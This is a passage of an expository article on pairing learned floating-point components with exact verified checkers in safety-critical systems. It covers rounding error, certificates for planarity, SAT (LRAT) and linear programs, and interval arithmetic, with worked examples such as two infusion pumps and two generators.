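# Learned floating-point components and exact verified checkers in safety-critical computation

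## Approximate answers, exact checks and the question of authority

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the coefficients, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks can read a scan, steer a vehicle or suggest a timetable within milliseconds. Their outputs are approximate numbers, and a user cannot tell from the output alone whether a particular answer is right.

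That gap matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill people or do other serious harm. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) notes that most users in 1985 ran their numerical simulations safely on the ground, whereas today such calculations also run on trains, aircraft and partly automated cars. Regulators have begun to write rules for learned components. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the aim is to support useful innovation while maintaining aviation's safety expectations.

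In one common design, the network finds an answer, and a much smaller program, the checker, checks it against the problem and accepts or rejects it. The checker computes exactly or with proven error bounds. The question of authority is which decisions the learned component may make by itself and which should have no effect until the checker has accepted them. Much of the answer depends on arithmetic.

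### Rounding, and the price of avoiding it

Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits times a power of two. Double precision, the common format for scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Most results do not fit in the available digits, so the machine rounds them. The IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985, requires each basic operation to give the same result as computing the exact answer and then rounding it. By default, results are rounded to the nearest available number, and ties go to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0.

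Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). For example, double-precision numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the tie rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. Evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives the correct result, 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) makes the same point using the same sum with a different rounding rule.

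Neural networks consist largely of long sums. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that the hardware and its scheduling software together determine the order of the additions, which the network's designer does not control. This order can change a floating-point result, but networks that compute in 8-bit integers avoid the problem because integer addition is associative. Graphics processors split a sum into blocks whose size depends on the chip model. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device typically repeats its own result, but different architectures may produce different results. Their matrix units also depart from the floating-point standard in ways the manufacturer has not officially documented. The same weights and input can therefore give different outputs on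 two machines.

Exact arithmetic works with integers or fractions of any length, so it never rounds and gives the same sum in every order. But the fractions grow. Multiplying two of them can double the number of digits, and a long calculation repeats this many times. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, needed an upper limit on how far each layer of a network can stretch its input. For one classifier of small photographs, an earlier program that used exact fractions took tens of hours. Murray ran the heavy multiplications in double precision, with a proved allowance for rounding, and used the smaller of two equivalent matrix products. This took 19.5 seconds, and the limits agreed with the earlier program's to within 4 parts in 10¹¹.

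The gap is narrower in optimisation. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new exact mode for SCIP, an open-source solver for planning problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Of 350 test cases that at least one setting solved within two hours, the ordinary floating-point solver solved 342 and the exact mode 161. Overall, the exact mode was about ten times slower, partly because it still lacks some features. It was only three to four times slower than a floating-point solver with the same features removed. People accept the slowdown because floating-point solvers can return faulty solutions, and *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) cites repeated reports of this.

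Checking an answer exactly can take far less computation than finding one exactly, especially if the answer comes with a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple program confirm it. For two standard kinds of certificate in linear optimisation, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time for an exact check grows in proportion to the size of the problem data and the certificate. A system can therefore search in floating point and use exact arithmetic only for the check.

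### A checker for two pumps

Suppose two infusion pumps feed the same drug into one patient, and their combined rate must stay strictly below 0.8 millilitres an hour. A network proposes 0.1 for one pump and 0.7 for the other. These add up to 0.8, which breaks the limit, but a checker that works in double precision accepts the proposal because it computes the sum as 0.7999999999999999.

That checker is not sound, because a sound checker never accepts a false claim. Doing the addition in exact arithmetic would not fix it, since 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 have no finite binary form and the error enters when the program reads them. Hojny and colleagues extended SCIP's file readers for this reason. A sound checker for the pumps reads "0.1" as 1/10, adds 7/10, gets 4/5 and rejects the claim. No patient would notice an excess this small, but the same mechanism turned a 1 into a 0 in the sum above.

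A complete checker accepts every true claim, given enough time. The checker with fractions is both sound and complete. A floating-point checker could instead require the computed total to be below 0.79. This is sound for nonnegative rates because the margin is much larger than the rounding error, but it is incomplete because it rejects 0.1 and 0.695, which the limit allows. After a rejection, the system needs a slower or more cautious fallback, which here might be a pair of fixed rates that a doctor approved in advance.

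The specification is the precise statement of the property that the checker tests. For the pumps, it requires that neither rate is negative and that the sum of the rates is strictly less than 4/5. Whoever writes the specification has to remember the first condition, because without it the checker would accept rates of −5 and 5.7, which sum to 0.7.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the pumps, this means the checker's code, the library that handles fractions, the compiler, the processor and whatever carries accepted rates to the pumps. The main attraction of the design is that the trusted base excludes the network, because nobody can verify a network by reading a million weights. An engineer can read a fifty-line checker, or go further and produce a machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts is correct, which makes it a verified checker.

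### Rounding error and learned error

People often run together two different ways in which a network's output can be wrong. One is rounding, and mathematicians have known how to bound it for decades. Barring numbers too large or too small for the format, every basic operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most a known constant u. In double precision u is 2⁻⁵³. In single precision, or float32, a common format for networks, it is 2⁻²⁴. From this one rule *TAO* (2025) derives the standard bound for a sum of n terms. If s is the exact sum and ŝ the computed one, then

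|ŝ − s| ≤ γ (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the right-hand side is just over 4. The actual error was 1, so the bound holds, and calculating it is enough to see that the computed 0 is unreliable. For a thousand positive float32 terms, the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum.

*LAMP* (2026) notes that a worst-case bound of this kind grows exponentially with the network's depth, so it may be too loose to use for a deep network. The rule about δ also assumes that the hardware follows the standard. Boldo and colleagues warn that the arithmetic of machine-learning chips is often not clearly documented, which makes it very hard to prove anything about a program that runs on them. Where the hardware is known, an analyst can still calculate a bound from the weights, the range of the inputs and the number format, without knowing how well the network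 performs its task.

No such formula exists for the other error, the difference between what the network computes and the right answer. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) illustrates this error with Sudoku. The neural solver SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles that resembled its training data, with 31 to 42 digits already filled in. On puzzles with the same rules but only 17 to 34 digits filled in, it solved 3.2%. SATNet had learned something that works on fuller grids and fails on emptier ones, and removing rounding error by computing with exact fractions would not correct that.

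Trained networks have become more accurate. A later one, AKOrN, reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles by making 4,096 attempts at each and taking a vote. But accuracy, as Kong and colleagues stress, is an average over many puzzles. Even if a network is 99.9% accurate, a user can't tell from the network alone whether its answer to a particular puzzle is correct. A checker can determine this by going through the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and comparing the grid with the clues. For most trained networks, nobody has proved a bound on the error for a new input.

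### Four roles for a learned component

How much harm such an error can do depends on what happens to the output next. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) compares several arrangements from existing research by where the authority to decide lies. These arrangements involve four roles.

A learned component has the least power when it only ranks candidates. For a solver searching through millions of combinations, the network suggests which to try first. A poor order wastes time, but it cannot produce a wrong answer as long as the solver discards candidates only for valid reasons. This condition is easy to break without noticing. Hojny and colleagues mention that some of SCIP's search heuristics, rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly, also gave the solver conclusions that certain values could not lead to a solution. The developers kept the heuristics in exact mode but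 switched off the unsafe conclusions.

The pump network goes further by producing a complete answer, which the checker accepts or rejects. Kong and colleagues recommend this arrangement for Sudoku and for industrial problems such as scheduling, with a conventional solver as the fallback. Sudoku gives little reason to use a neural network, since by their figures a fast conventional solver needs about 3 microseconds per puzzle. The arrangement is useful when answers are slow to find but quick to check.

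A vehicle or an aircraft needs a new command many times a second, and each command changes what is possible afterwards. A learned controller can act under a guard, a run-time check that replaces the controller's action when safety can no longer be shown. The Simplex architecture, which goes back to the late 1990s, places an untrusted controller behind a verified decision module. Its learned version, Neural Simplex, hands control to a safe controller when necessary. Shielding, a related method, restricts the actions open to the learned controller. A guard only has to establish that the system can still stay safe after an action, not that the action is a good one.

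Finally, a network can run with no check on its outputs if someone proves before deployment that every input in a stated region leads to an acceptable output. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved 12 of 15 small networks correct in this way, though a language model had written their weights directly, with no training on data. One of the 12 gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, after the researchers corrected a constant that had made every answer a day off. Given a date outside that range, it returns some weekday without warning, so the *input* still has to be checked. Because nothing checks the outputs, the trusted base now includes the network and the arithmetic it runs on.

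ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, describes a scheme that rates AI inside a safety function as highly critical and AI used in development as less critical. KAN adds that the scheme leaves out the risk from the system as a whole. That criticism seems fair, because a network that proposes rates for a drug pump and one that proposes seating plans have the same role but very different risks.

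### The argument for leaving authority with the checker

The case for the checker rests on four premises:

1. The checker is sound.
2. No output of the learned component takes effect unless the checker accepts it.
3. The property that the checker tests is the one that safety needs.
4. A safe fallback is available in time.

If all four premises hold, the system is safe whatever the network does. By the second premise, everything the system does either is a proposal the checker accepted or comes from the fallback. An accepted proposal has the tested property because the checker is sound, and by the third premise that property is enough for safety. The fallback is safe by the fourth premise. For a guard, a "proposal" is a single control action. For a network that acts alone, a network verifier replaces the checker and runs once, in advance. A network verifier is a tool that tries to prove a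 property for every input in a region.

Safety does not require the network to be accurate or the checker to be complete. A network that returned random numbers would leave the pumps safe but nearly useless, since the fallback would be running most of the time. Accuracy and completeness affect performance by determining how often the system benefits from the learned component, and engineers can trade them against cost without reopening the safety case. Kong and colleagues limit their version of the argument to problems where people can write down the constraints, checking takes much less computation than solving, and violations have serious consequences.

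Each premise can fail. The checker may contain a bug, or its proof may apply to real numbers while the machine computes in floating point. A maintenance mode may let rates reach the pumps unchecked. The syringe may hold the wrong drug, which the checker cannot detect from the total rate. The fallback may come too late or be dangerous itself. For example, switching both pumps off could endanger a patient who depends on the drug.

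## Certificates that make an answer checkable

For the Sudoku grid and the two infusion pumps, the checker needed only the proposed answer. Other answers contain much less information that a checker can use. If a program reports that no timetable satisfies a school's rules, a checker that receives only the word "impossible" would have to solve the whole problem again.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, a survey of the subject, ask for more from the program. For an input x, a certifying algorithm returns an answer y together with a witness w, which is their word for a certificate. A witness predicate W(x, y, w) is a test with the property that

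if W(x, y, w) is true, then y is a correct answer for x.

The checker is the program that evaluates W. The survey also requires, informally, that W be trivial to evaluate and that the proof that W implies correctness be simple. The second condition rules out using a log of the whole computation as w and having the checker replay it. A replay would confirm only that the program produced y, so the user would still need a proof that the program is correct to conclude that y is right.

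A correct certifying program supplies a valid witness for every input, so its checker never rejects its output. A neural network can also supply an answer and a witness, but without a guarantee that the witness is valid.

The checker must also use the original input x. If a checker for a sorting program confirmed only that the output was in order, a program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same elements as the input. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found this kind of mistake in a solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one in its input.

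Some certificates work only if the input meets a condition. Binary search looks for a number z in a sorted list. If z is missing, the certificate is a position where one entry is smaller than z and the next is larger, which two comparisons confirm. If the list is unsorted, z could still be elsewhere in it. Checking the order means reading the whole list, which takes far longer than the search. The certificate therefore proves only that either z is missing or the list is out of order, and something else in the system has to guarantee the order.

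### Odd cycles, planar graphs and the LEDA bug

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. Suppose the vertices are chemicals and an edge joins any two that must not share a storeroom. Two storerooms are enough if the graph is bipartite, meaning that every vertex can be coloured red or blue so that each edge joins a red vertex to a blue one.

A certifying program returns such a colouring with a "yes", and the checker checks each edge. With a "no", the program returns an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so in a ring of five chemicals, making A red forces B to be blue, C red, D blue and E red. But E and A share an edge, so no such colouring exists, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

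The usual algorithm colours one vertex red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on. To produce both certificates, it only needs to also record which neighbour gave each vertex its colour. If some edge has the same colour at both ends, the algorithm follows the records back from each end until the two paths meet. The path lengths are either both even or both odd, so their sum is even, and adding the edge makes the cycle odd.

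A user who receives an odd cycle needs only the argument about alternating colours to trust that particular "no". The user doesn't need to know the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle, which guarantees that the program can always find a certificate.

This difference matters more for planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper with no edges crossing. LEDA, a popular library of algorithms, gained a planarity test in 1991, based on an algorithm well known to be correct. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The developers needed some days to find the bug, which had gone undetected through two years of intensive use, according to *Certifying 3-Edge-Connectivity* by Mehlhorn, Neumann and Schmidt. The program had always supplied an embedding, which amounts to a drawing,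 with a "yes", but it supplied no evidence with a "no", including the wrong one in this case.

Kuratowski proved in 1930 that every non-planar graph contains a copy of one of two small graphs, possibly with extra vertices along the edges, and such a copy can serve as a certificate for "no". One of the small graphs, K₅, has five vertices and an edge between every pair. The other, K₃,₃, has two groups of three vertices and an edge from each vertex in one group to each in the other. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) points out that the user needs only the easy direction of the theorem, that a graph containing such a copy is not planar.

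Euler's formula implies that K₅ has no planar drawing. The formula states that n + f = m + 2 for any connected planar drawing with n vertices, m edges and f faces, where the faces are the regions between edges, including the outside region. K₅ has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so a planar drawing would have 7 faces. But each face touches at least three edges and each edge touches at most two faces, so 10 edges allow at most 20/3 faces, which rounds down to 6.

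Mehlhorn and Näher thought the known fast methods for finding a Kuratowski copy were too complicated to implement, so they began with a slow one. It tries each edge in turn and deletes it if the rest of the graph is still non-planar. The remaining edges form a Kuratowski copy. This method calls the planarity test repeatedly, so a bug in the test could make the certificate wrong, but the checker would then reject it. They later developed a fast method. McConnell and colleagues report that the finished planarity module is 900 lines long and its two checkers are 130.

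### From program checking to proof-carrying code

Certificates are much older than computers. The extended form of Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers and also writes it as a combination of them. For 252 and 198, it returns 18 and the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, and therefore 18. Since 18 itself divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor.

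In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan considered programs that return only their ordinary answer. As McConnell and colleagues describe the theory, the checker may use random numbers and may run the program on other inputs. It accepts with high probability if the program is right on every input, and rejects with high probability if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

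A later extension also corrects errors. Suppose an adder is right for most pairs of numbers but not all. To find x + y, a program picks a random r and has the adder compute (x + r) + (y − r). The adder might be wrong for the pair (x, y), but it will probably be right for all three of the random additions that replace it. For safety, one drawback is that such guarantees are only probabilistic. Another is that the theory assumes checkers are correct while allowing them to be complicated programs, which is why McConnell and colleagues insist on simple ones.

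Computer scientists working on mathematical proof had arrived at a similar design in the 1970s. Robin Milner's LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), a program for checking proofs, stored every step and ran out of memory on large proofs. For its successor, begun in Edinburgh around 1973, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the steps. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof. To ensure that nothing unproved could count as a theorem, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. The axioms are theorems from the start, and only the logic's inference rules can produce new ones. The programming language rejects any code that would create a theorem another way.

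The kernel is the code that implements the rules. People can write proof-search procedures of any complexity around it, but the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* explains that these procedures must convert the proofs they find into basic inferences that the kernel can check. A mistake in a search procedure can therefore make a proof attempt fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Only the kernel needs to be right, although Gordon recalls that early versions of HOL, a descendant of LCF, had rules for definitions that allowed contradictions.

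The LCF design is still in use. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) describes an Amazon Web Services project with 260,000 lines written for Isabelle, a later proof assistant in the LCF style. The proofs cover the core of a small program that enforces separation in the company's cloud servers.

Because LCF discards the steps, it leaves no certificate to pass on, and anyone who doubts a theorem has to run the proof again. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, the producer of a program sends it with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, such as never writing outside its own area of memory. The receiving computer checks this certificate before running the program, so it doesn't need to trust the producer. The proof covers every run of the program, whereas a two-colouring certifies only one answer about one graph.

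### Why "no" and "optimal" are harder to certify

A "yes" often means that something exists, such as a colouring or a timetable, and that thing is the certificate. A "no" is a claim about every candidate, so no single candidate can certify it. Philipp stresses that this matters in computer security, where the most reassuring results are negative, such as finding that no attack path exists or that no input violates the policy. Philipp also found four solvers that reported "no solution" for problems that had one, including z3, which the program verifier Verus uses.

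"Optimal" includes a "no" as well, because it means that no better solution exists. Suppose a club wants to form as many pairs as possible from a list of acceptable pairs, with nobody in more than one. The mathematician Jack Edmonds found a certificate that gives every member a whole number as a label. In each acceptable pair, either one person has the label 1 or both have the same label, which is at least 2. If nᵢ members have label i, no arrangement can contain more than

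n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

pairs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This holds because each pair uses up either a person with label 1 or two people with the same higher label. For three members who all accept one another, labelling everyone 2 gives a limit of ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, so a single pair is the best possible. LEDA's program for this problem has 280 lines and its checker 26, though Alkassar and colleagues note that even this checker lacked a necessary test in its published version.

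A "yes" answer is sometimes harder to certify than a "no" because it covers all cases. For example, a graph is 3-edge-connected if it stays in one piece after the removal of any two edges. To certify "no", a program only has to output two edges whose removal splits the graph, whereas "yes" is a claim about every pair of edges. Mehlhorn and colleagues report that the earlier fast algorithms certified only "no" answers. Their own algorithm certifies "yes" with a sequence of steps that builds the graph from two vertices joined by three parallel edges. There are three kinds of step, and all of them preserve 3-edge-connectivity.

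### Refuting four clauses with LRAT

Certificates for "no" are especially well developed for propositional satisfiability, or SAT. The unknowns in a SAT problem are variables that can be true or false. A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies all the clauses. Philipp's example has two variables and four clauses:

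1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four possible assignments violates one clause, so the answer is "no". With 300 variables, the number of assignments has 91 digits, which is too many to check one by one. A clausal proof instead adds new clauses that follow from the earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy because it contains no condition that could be met.

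LRAT (linear resolution asymmetric tautology) is a format for such proofs. Each step contains a new clause and a list of hints, the numbers of the earlier clauses the checker should use, in order. Two steps are enough here.

| Step | New clause | Hints | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assume that x is false. Clause 1 forces y to be true. Clause 2 is now violated, so x must be true. |
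| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true. Clause 3 forces y to be true. Clause 4 is now violated. |

In each step, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and works through the hints. Every hint except the last must have only one condition that could still hold, which fixes a variable's value. The last must be a clause that these values violate. The empty clause requires no assumption, so step 6 shows that the original four clauses cannot all be true.

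The checker never searches, which keeps it small enough to verify. In the related DRAT format, the proof contains no hints, so the checker has to find the right clauses itself. Wrong hints don't affect soundness. If step 5 listed clauses 1 and 3, the checker would get y from clause 1, find that clause 3 already holds, and reject the proof. LRAT also permits a weaker step, whose new clause may rule out some solutions as long as it doesn't rule out all of them. This is safe in a refutation because a formula that had a solution at the start would still have one at the end.

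Philipp had AI agents write verified checkers for LRAT and for an extended format that covers z3's reasoning about numbers and other data. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 z3 answers that the verification of 20 software packages depended on. The extended format includes a kind of step for linear inequalities, whose certificate is a list of fractions.

### Adding up inequalities

McConnell and colleagues report that version 4.2 of Mathematica, a commercial mathematics system, returned 2 when asked for the smallest x with x = 1 and x = 2. These conditions imply x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no such x exists.

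According to Farkas' lemma, every contradictory system of linear inequalities has a refutation of this kind. Write the system as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of unknowns and each row of A and b gives one inequality. If no v satisfies it, there is a list of multipliers y, one for each inequality, with

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results makes the unknowns cancel, which leaves 0 ≤ yᵀb, a false statement. Again, the user needs only this easy direction. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a short checker that tests the three conditions in exact arithmetic, as a building block for proofs about neural networks. The paper also shows that a certificate for a system with d unknowns never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers, so it can be short even with thousands of inequalities.

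Multipliers can also certify a bound. A linear program asks for the smallest value of a cost cᵀx, subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0. Its dual is a second linear program that asks for the largest value of bᵀy, subject to Aᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0. Weak duality states that for any x and y that satisfy their own constraints,

bᵀy ≤ yᵀAx ≤ cᵀx.

The first inequality holds because y ≥ 0 and Ax ≥ b, and the second because x ≥ 0 and Aᵀy ≤ c. So any allowed y, however it was found, gives a lower bound on the objective value cᵀx for every allowed x. Strong duality, which is harder to prove, guarantees that the best lower bound equals the lowest objective value if both programs have allowed solutions. Every optimal x therefore has a certificate y that proves it optimal.

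### Two generators

Suppose two generators must together supply at least 100 megawatts. The first costs 20 per megawatt and can supply at most 60. The second costs 30 per megawatt and has no limit. If they supply a and b megawatts, the task is to

minimise 20a + 30b, subject to a + b ≥ 100, a ≤ 60, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

The best plan is to run the cheap generator at its limit, so a = 60 and b = 40, at a cost of 2400. A checker would not have the optimum for a problem of realistic size.

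A network proposes a = 59.9 and b = 40.2. The checker reads these as exact fractions and confirms that they satisfy every constraint. The total supply is 100.1 and the cost is 1198 + 1206 = 2404. This proves that the plan is allowed, but it doesn't show how much cheaper another plan might be.

For that purpose the network also proposes two dual values, u = 29.99 for the demand and v = 9.95 for the limit on the first generator. Multiplying a + b ≥ 100 by u and −a ≥ −60 by v, then adding, gives

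(u − v)a + ub ≥ 100u − 60v.

The left-hand side is at most the cost 20a + 30b if u − v ≤ 20 and u ≤ 30. These are the dual constraints, and for any nonnegative u and v that satisfy them, 100u − 60v is a lower bound on the cost.

| Dual values (u, v) | u − v, at most 20 | 100u − 60v | Valid lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed: 29.99, 9.95 | 20.04 | 2402 | No |
| Repaired: 29.99, 9.99 | 20 | 2399.6 | Yes |
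| Optimal: 30, 10 | 20 | 2400 | Yes |

The proposed values violate the first dual constraint by only 0.04, but the claimed lower bound of 2402 is higher than the true optimum. With this false bound, the plan would appear to cost at most 0.09% more than the best plan. A user who tolerates 0.1% would accept it, although it costs 0.17% more. A solver that ruled out every plan cheaper than 2402 as impossible would discard the optimum.

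The repair raises v until the constraint holds, setting v = u − 20 = 9.99 exactly. This lowers the bound by 60 × 0.04 = 2.4, to 2399.6. Because 2404 exceeds this bound by 4.4, the plan is provably within 0.19% of optimal. If the network had proposed a u above 30, the repair would have had to lower u to 30 first. Raising v would not have helped, because the second generator has no limit and so v does not appear in its constraint.

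McConnell and colleagues describe the same kind of repair for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A floating-point solver returns dual values that may break some constraints. A simple program replaces negative values with zero where the dual forbids them, then raises another group of values until every constraint holds. The result is always a valid lower bound, but how close it is to the optimum depends on the proposed values. In the generator example, repairing a poor guess of u = 25 and v = 0 raises v to 5 and gives a bound of 2200, which would only show that the plan is within about 9.3% of optimal.

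With a little more work, a checker can also recover the exact optimum. The network's plan is close to both the demand and the first generator's limit, which suggests that the best plan meets both exactly. Substituting a = 60 into a + b = 100 gives b = 40. In the matching dual equations, substituting u = 30 into u − v = 20 gives v = 10. Both solutions satisfy their constraints and have the value 2400, so weak duality proves them optimal. Exact solvers use this method on large problems. They use floating point to guess which constraints hold with equality, then solve the resulting equations in exact arithmetic. If the guess is wrong, the solution violates a constraint and the check fails.

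### When certificates are too long or too costly

Not every true "no" has a short certificate that anyone knows how to write. For an unsatisfiable SAT problem, the proof may be exponentially longer than the problem itself. McConnell and colleagues relate this to complexity theory. If both answers to a yes/no question always had certificates of moderate length that a program could check quickly, the question would belong to the class NP ∩ coNP, and nobody has shown that SAT does. (Moderate and quick here mean that the length and the checking time grow at most like a fixed power of the input size.)

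The survey argues that long certificates can still be useful. In its best example, David Applegate and colleagues certified that a travelling salesman tour through 85,900 cities, which a heuristic had found without proof, was optimal. They divided the possible tours into groups and computed a lower bound on tour length for each group, until the bounds ruled out a shorter tour in every group.

Finding even a short certificate may take longer than finding the answer. For two-colouring and for pairing people up, the extra time is negligible. For planarity, certification makes the program two to ten times slower. In 2010, the best certifying algorithm for testing whether a graph stays connected after the loss of any two *vertices* took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while ordinary algorithms took time proportional to the size. Later certifying algorithms closed that gap.

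In theory, such a gap is never necessary. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. Its certificate consists of the program's text, the correctness proof and a record of the run. In the talk *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn (2014) admitted that he still believed the opposite should be true. The theorem is of little use for a learned component because most networks have no correctness proof to put in the certificate.

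A network might propose a timetable in milliseconds while a conventional solver takes hours to prove that no shorter one exists. If safety depends only on the timetable obeying the rules, the system doesn't need that proof. Likewise, the operator of the two generators can confirm that 59.9 + 40.2 covers the demand without any dual values, and the only risk is paying too much. But some safety claims also state that something doesn't exist, for instance an input in a given range that makes a controller steer into a wall. Engineers must then find the certificate, however much computation that takes, or give up the guarantee.

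## Certified bounds computed in floating point

The checks in the last section used exact fractions, which become slow when a program repeats a check millions of times. But a safety claim seldom depends on the exact value of a quantity. To confirm that a total dose stays below its limit, a checker only needs a number that is provably above the total and still below the limit. Such a number is called a certified bound, and ordinary floating-point hardware can compute one.

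### Rounding outwards

Besides rounding to the nearest number, processors that follow the IEEE 754 standard support directed rounding, which always rounds up or always rounds down. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) defines x rounded up as the smallest floating-point number that is at least x, and x rounded down as the largest that is at most x.

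Interval arithmetic uses both directions. It replaces each number with two endpoints that enclose it, and computes new endpoints that enclose every possible result:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c rounded down, b + d rounded up]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d rounded down, b − c rounded up]

Interval arithmetic bounds a product by the smallest and largest of the four products of the endpoints. It can divide only if the divisor's interval does not contain zero.

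The endpoints can also be fractions. The proofs in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (2026) involve square roots, which usually can't be written exactly as fractions. To enclose √(u/v), the checker picks a whole number D and finds the largest whole number k with k² ≤ uD²/v. The root then lies between k/D and (k + 1)/D. For √2 and D = 100, k is 141, because 20,000 is between 141² = 19,881 and 142² = 20,164. So √2 is between 1.41 and 1.42.

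An interval checker for the two infusion pumps would enclose 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 between neighbouring floating-point numbers as it reads them. The upper bound on the total is then 0.8 or slightly more, so the checker does not accept, because it cannot confirm that the total is below the limit. It accepts 0.1 and 0.695, which the cruder floating-point check with its threshold of 0.79 rejects. Only exact arithmetic can decide the first case, where the total equals the limit, because binary intervals around 0.8 overlap at any precision.

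Intervals can also be much too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, the subtraction rule gives

x − x = [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1],

although the answer is always 0. The rule ignores the fact that both intervals stand for the same x, so it allows for the first being 0 while the second is 1. Splitting [0, 1] into ten parts and treating each separately narrows the result to about [−0.1, 0.1]. Rewriting the formula can work better. On [0, 1], the expression x(1 − x) never exceeds 1/4, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]. The equivalent form 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² contains x only once and gives [0, 1/4], which is exactly right. In a long calculation the excess width can build up until the interval confirms nothing. The checker is then still sound, but it rejects many true claims.

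### Why a tolerance is not a bound

Most optimisation programs handle rounding with a tolerance. They treat a constraint as satisfied if the solution violates it by no more than, say, 10⁻⁶. The tolerance is a setting, not an error bound, because nobody has proved that a solution within it is close to a true one.

Suppose a water company is deciding which pipes to build. A common way to write the problem gives each pipe an unknown z, which must be 0 (don't build) or 1 (build), and requires that

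flow ≤ 1,000,000 × z.

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver accepts z = 0.000001 as zero. The constraint then allows a flow of 1 through a pipe that will not be built.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, re-examined the decisions of the floating-point version of the open-source solver SCIP at its default tolerance of 10⁻⁶. For one test problem, SCIP reported a lowest cost of 83, while exact arithmetic shows that every solution costs at least 1,243,230. For another, it reported that no solution existed, although the exact solver found one. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ removed many but not all of the errors and made the search considerably longer.

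### Left turn or right turn?

Anyone who walks from a point a to a point b and then heads for c turns left, turns right or goes straight on. Programs that build maps and meshes have to decide which, often millions of times in one run. The answer is the sign of a determinant:

D = (aₓ − cₓ)(b_y − c_y) − (a_y − c_y)(bₓ − cₓ).

A positive D means left, a negative D means right, and zero means the points lie on a straight line. When D is close to zero, rounding can change its sign, and the answers may contradict one another. Bartels, Fisikopoulos and Weiser (2023), in *Fast floating-point filters for robust predicates*, describe a point very close to the shared edge of two triangles. A standard program compiled for one type of processor placed the point outside both triangles but inside the shape they form together.

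In 1996 Shewchuk, in *Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates*, published a test that gets the sign right and rarely needs more than ordinary floating point. It first computes D in double precision. If L and R are the two computed products, so that D is L − R, it then computes

E = (3ε + 16ε²)(|L| + |R|), where ε = 2⁻⁵³,

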